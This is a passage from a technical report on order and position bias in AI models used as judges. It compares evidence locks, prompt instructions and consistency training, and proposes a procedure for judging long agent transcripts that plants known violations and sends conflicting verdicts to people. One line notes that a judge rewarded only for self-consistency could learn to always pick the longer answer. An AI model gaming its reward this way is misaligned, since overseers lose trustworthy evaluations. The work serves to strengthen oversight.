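| Pointwise lock | 3 | 6,825 | 67% / 69% | 19% / 13% |

Compared with structured judging, the evidence lock reduced agreement with people by 4.3 points for Claude and 5.6 for GPT-5, and increased order inconsistency by 9.5 and 8.0 points, respectively. Agreement under the evidence lock was also lower than under standard judging in all six combinations of judge and dataset. Listing evidence did no harm as long as the judge could still see the answers.

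The likely reason is that the notes lose information that the final call cannot recover. In an exploratory analysis, a model checked whether Claude's explanations included the criterion that had decided the matter for people. They did 73% of the time with standard judging, 65% with the evidence lock and 62% with the pointwise lock.

Singh's experiment cannot identify the exact cause, because the lock simultaneously adds a call, separates extraction from the decision and removes the source text. The extra calls may also have added random variation. Both judges could give different answers to identical prompts, and Singh does not report how often they did so. Random variation might explain some of the inconsistency, but it does not easily explain why, for GPT-5, the procedure with the most calls was less inconsistent than the two-call lock.

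The pointwise lock also gives reason for caution about judging segments separately, because it shows that reading the parts in isolation does not guarantee a stable verdict. The methods differ in that a model compared the two sets of notes instead of adding likelihood ratios. Even so, the source text should stay available when the judge decides, with notes or segment scores as an aid. Most of the answers were short, so the loss from using notes alone could be smaller for very long records, where a judge may overlook evidence in the full text. Copying whole passages into the notes instead of summarising them would also preserve more detail.

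### Telling the judge to ignore order

An instruction adds less computation than any other control, since it takes one more sentence in the prompt and no extra model calls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends telling the judge that the order of the responses should not influence its evaluation. The evidence for this is poor. Xu and colleagues compared several prompts for judging with a five-point rubric and measured how strongly a score's position affected the judge's choice.

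| Change to the prompt | Position bias relative to the basic prompt |
|---|---|
| Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options | 0.99 |
| Asking it to check the options step by step | 0.92 |
| Asking it to score again after seeing its first score | 0.94 |
| Describing the scores in prose instead of a list | 1.21 |
| Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale | 0.66 |

The instruction had almost no effect. Worked examples reduced the bias by a third, perhaps because they made the meaning of each score clearer, so position affected the scores less. In the experiments described earlier, telling models to rely on an attachment over a conflicting description also did not remove the order effect.

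### Training judges to be consistent

Training can reduce an order effect without extra calls during judging, but the developer needs access to the model's weights and has to pay for the training. The simplest method is to randomise the order of the answers during training, so that favouring one position does not earn the model more reward. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) did this when collecting rewards with its judge, Rubric-ARM. The judge's accuracy stayed stable when the order of the answers changed, whereas the accuracy of an older judge, RRM-7B, on a test of instruction following was 75.8% in one order and 29.6% in the other.

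*Writing-Zero* (2025) tracked a judge's preference for the first or second answer during reinforcement learning. The judge favoured the second at first, but its choices moved towards an even split as training continued. The split still varied between batches of training data until the researchers added a weighting for position bias. An even split is only weak evidence of consistency, because opposite preferences can cancel out.

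A stricter approach counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders. A judge that always chose the first slot would score zero, although it would be right half the time on randomly ordered pairs. A judge that guessed independently each time would score 25%. *ConsistRM* (2026) used a two-order standard to test a judge that learns from the consistency of its own outputs, and reported less position bias than in the original model. Gains from voting over several outputs were unstable in the original model but steady in the trained one. With enough votes, the 4-billion-parameter judge matched a model twice its size.

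A judge rewarded only for agreeing with itself could learn to always choose the longer answer, so the reward also needs some measure of correctness. All three projects measured order effects between two answers, so their results don't show that the training would reduce order effects within a long transcript.

Calibration training, which rewards a judge for accurate probabilities, targets order effects less directly. If the judge's probability is 0.10 too low in one order and 0.10 too high in the other, a reward based on squared error falls by only 0.01 on average, so the pressure to remove the difference is weak. In EDB-Bio, reinforcement learning with such a reward seems to have reduced the position effect, but the most accurate forecaster still had the largest position effect.

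### A procedure for long transcripts

A developer can't average over random orders of a transcript, because an agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones. Chlon and colleagues limit their method to material whose order carries no information and explicitly exclude chronology. It is safer to keep the transcript fixed and change only the order in which the judge reviews it. The following procedure combines tested ideas with untested ones.

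1. Divide the transcript into segments, and keep the original timestamps and step numbers. Researchers have tested timestamps in short prompts, but their use here is a proposal.
2. Have the judge read the whole transcript in chronological order and give a verdict. This is ordinary practice.
3. Repeat the reading with the segments in other review orders, such as the last segment first. The prompt should explain that the timestamps give the true sequence. This step is a proposal.
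4. Score each segment in a separate call, and compare the combined result with the whole reading. This is also a proposal, and Singh's results suggest that the segment scores should not decide the verdict.
5. On a sample of transcripts, plant the same known violation early in one copy and late in another. Researchers have tested planted faults and moved evidence separately, but using the two together in long agent transcripts is a proposal.
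6. Send transcripts with conflicting verdicts to a person, along with the full record. This step is a proposal too.

A change of verdict in step 3 could mean the judge lost track of the chronology. Timestamps may not prevent this, since they did not fully remove the order effect in the earlier experiment with small models. Asking the judge a factual question, such as whether a deleted file exists at the end, can help distinguish this confusion from a bias in weighing the evidence.

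A conflict in step 4 may mean that the whole reading gave too little weight to a segment, or that the segment scores counted related evidence twice or missed a connection between steps. The scores can't show which explanation is right, so they should be used only to flag the transcript for review.

The planted violation has to make sense both near the start of the transcript and near the end. For example, an agent could open a customer's private record unnecessarily at either point. Deleting a file would be a poor choice if later steps use it. The unaltered transcript serves as a control, as in Mohammadi's customer-support experiment.

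For a 30,000-token transcript with six equal segments and 1,000 tokens of instructions, a single reading takes 31,000 input tokens. Reading the transcript in two more orders adds 62,000, and reading each of the six segments separately adds 36,000. The total is nine calls and 129,000 tokens, about four times the cost of one reading before caching. A developer could reduce this by using the full procedure only for high-stakes or borderline cases. The planted violations need extra calls, but only on a sample.

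The detective-story debates suggest that human reviewers can have order effects too. If two people review a disputed transcript, one could start with the early evidence and the other with the late evidence, with the full chronology available to both.

### Matching the control to the task

The number of calls in the table is for one verdict unless it says otherwise.

| Type of judging | Suitable control | Model calls | What remains |
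|---|---|---|---|
| One pair of answers | Judge both orders, then average the log-odds or record conflicts as ties | 2 | Biases unrelated to the slot, and order within each answer |
| Many comparisons among the same models | Estimate slot preferences with DIAL and add some human labels | Little more than 1 per pair | Slot preferences that vary between pairs |
| Score from a written list | Average over random orders of the list | 3–5 | Harshness or leniency |
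| Several criteria | Judge each criterion separately | 1 per criterion | Some halo, and bias from the order of the scores |
| Evidence in arbitrary order | Average over sampled orders | 1 per order | Errors that occur in every order |
| Many separate items | Use one prompt per item with cached instructions | 1 per item | The judge's errors on single items |
| Revised work | Start a fresh session and hide the old score | 1 | Order effects within the work itself |
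| Running score | Start a fresh call at each step and hide earlier scores | 1 per step | Overreaction to new evidence |
| Long transcript | Compare a chronological reading with other review orders and segment scores, then send conflicts to a person | 9 in the six-segment example | Errors common to all the readings |
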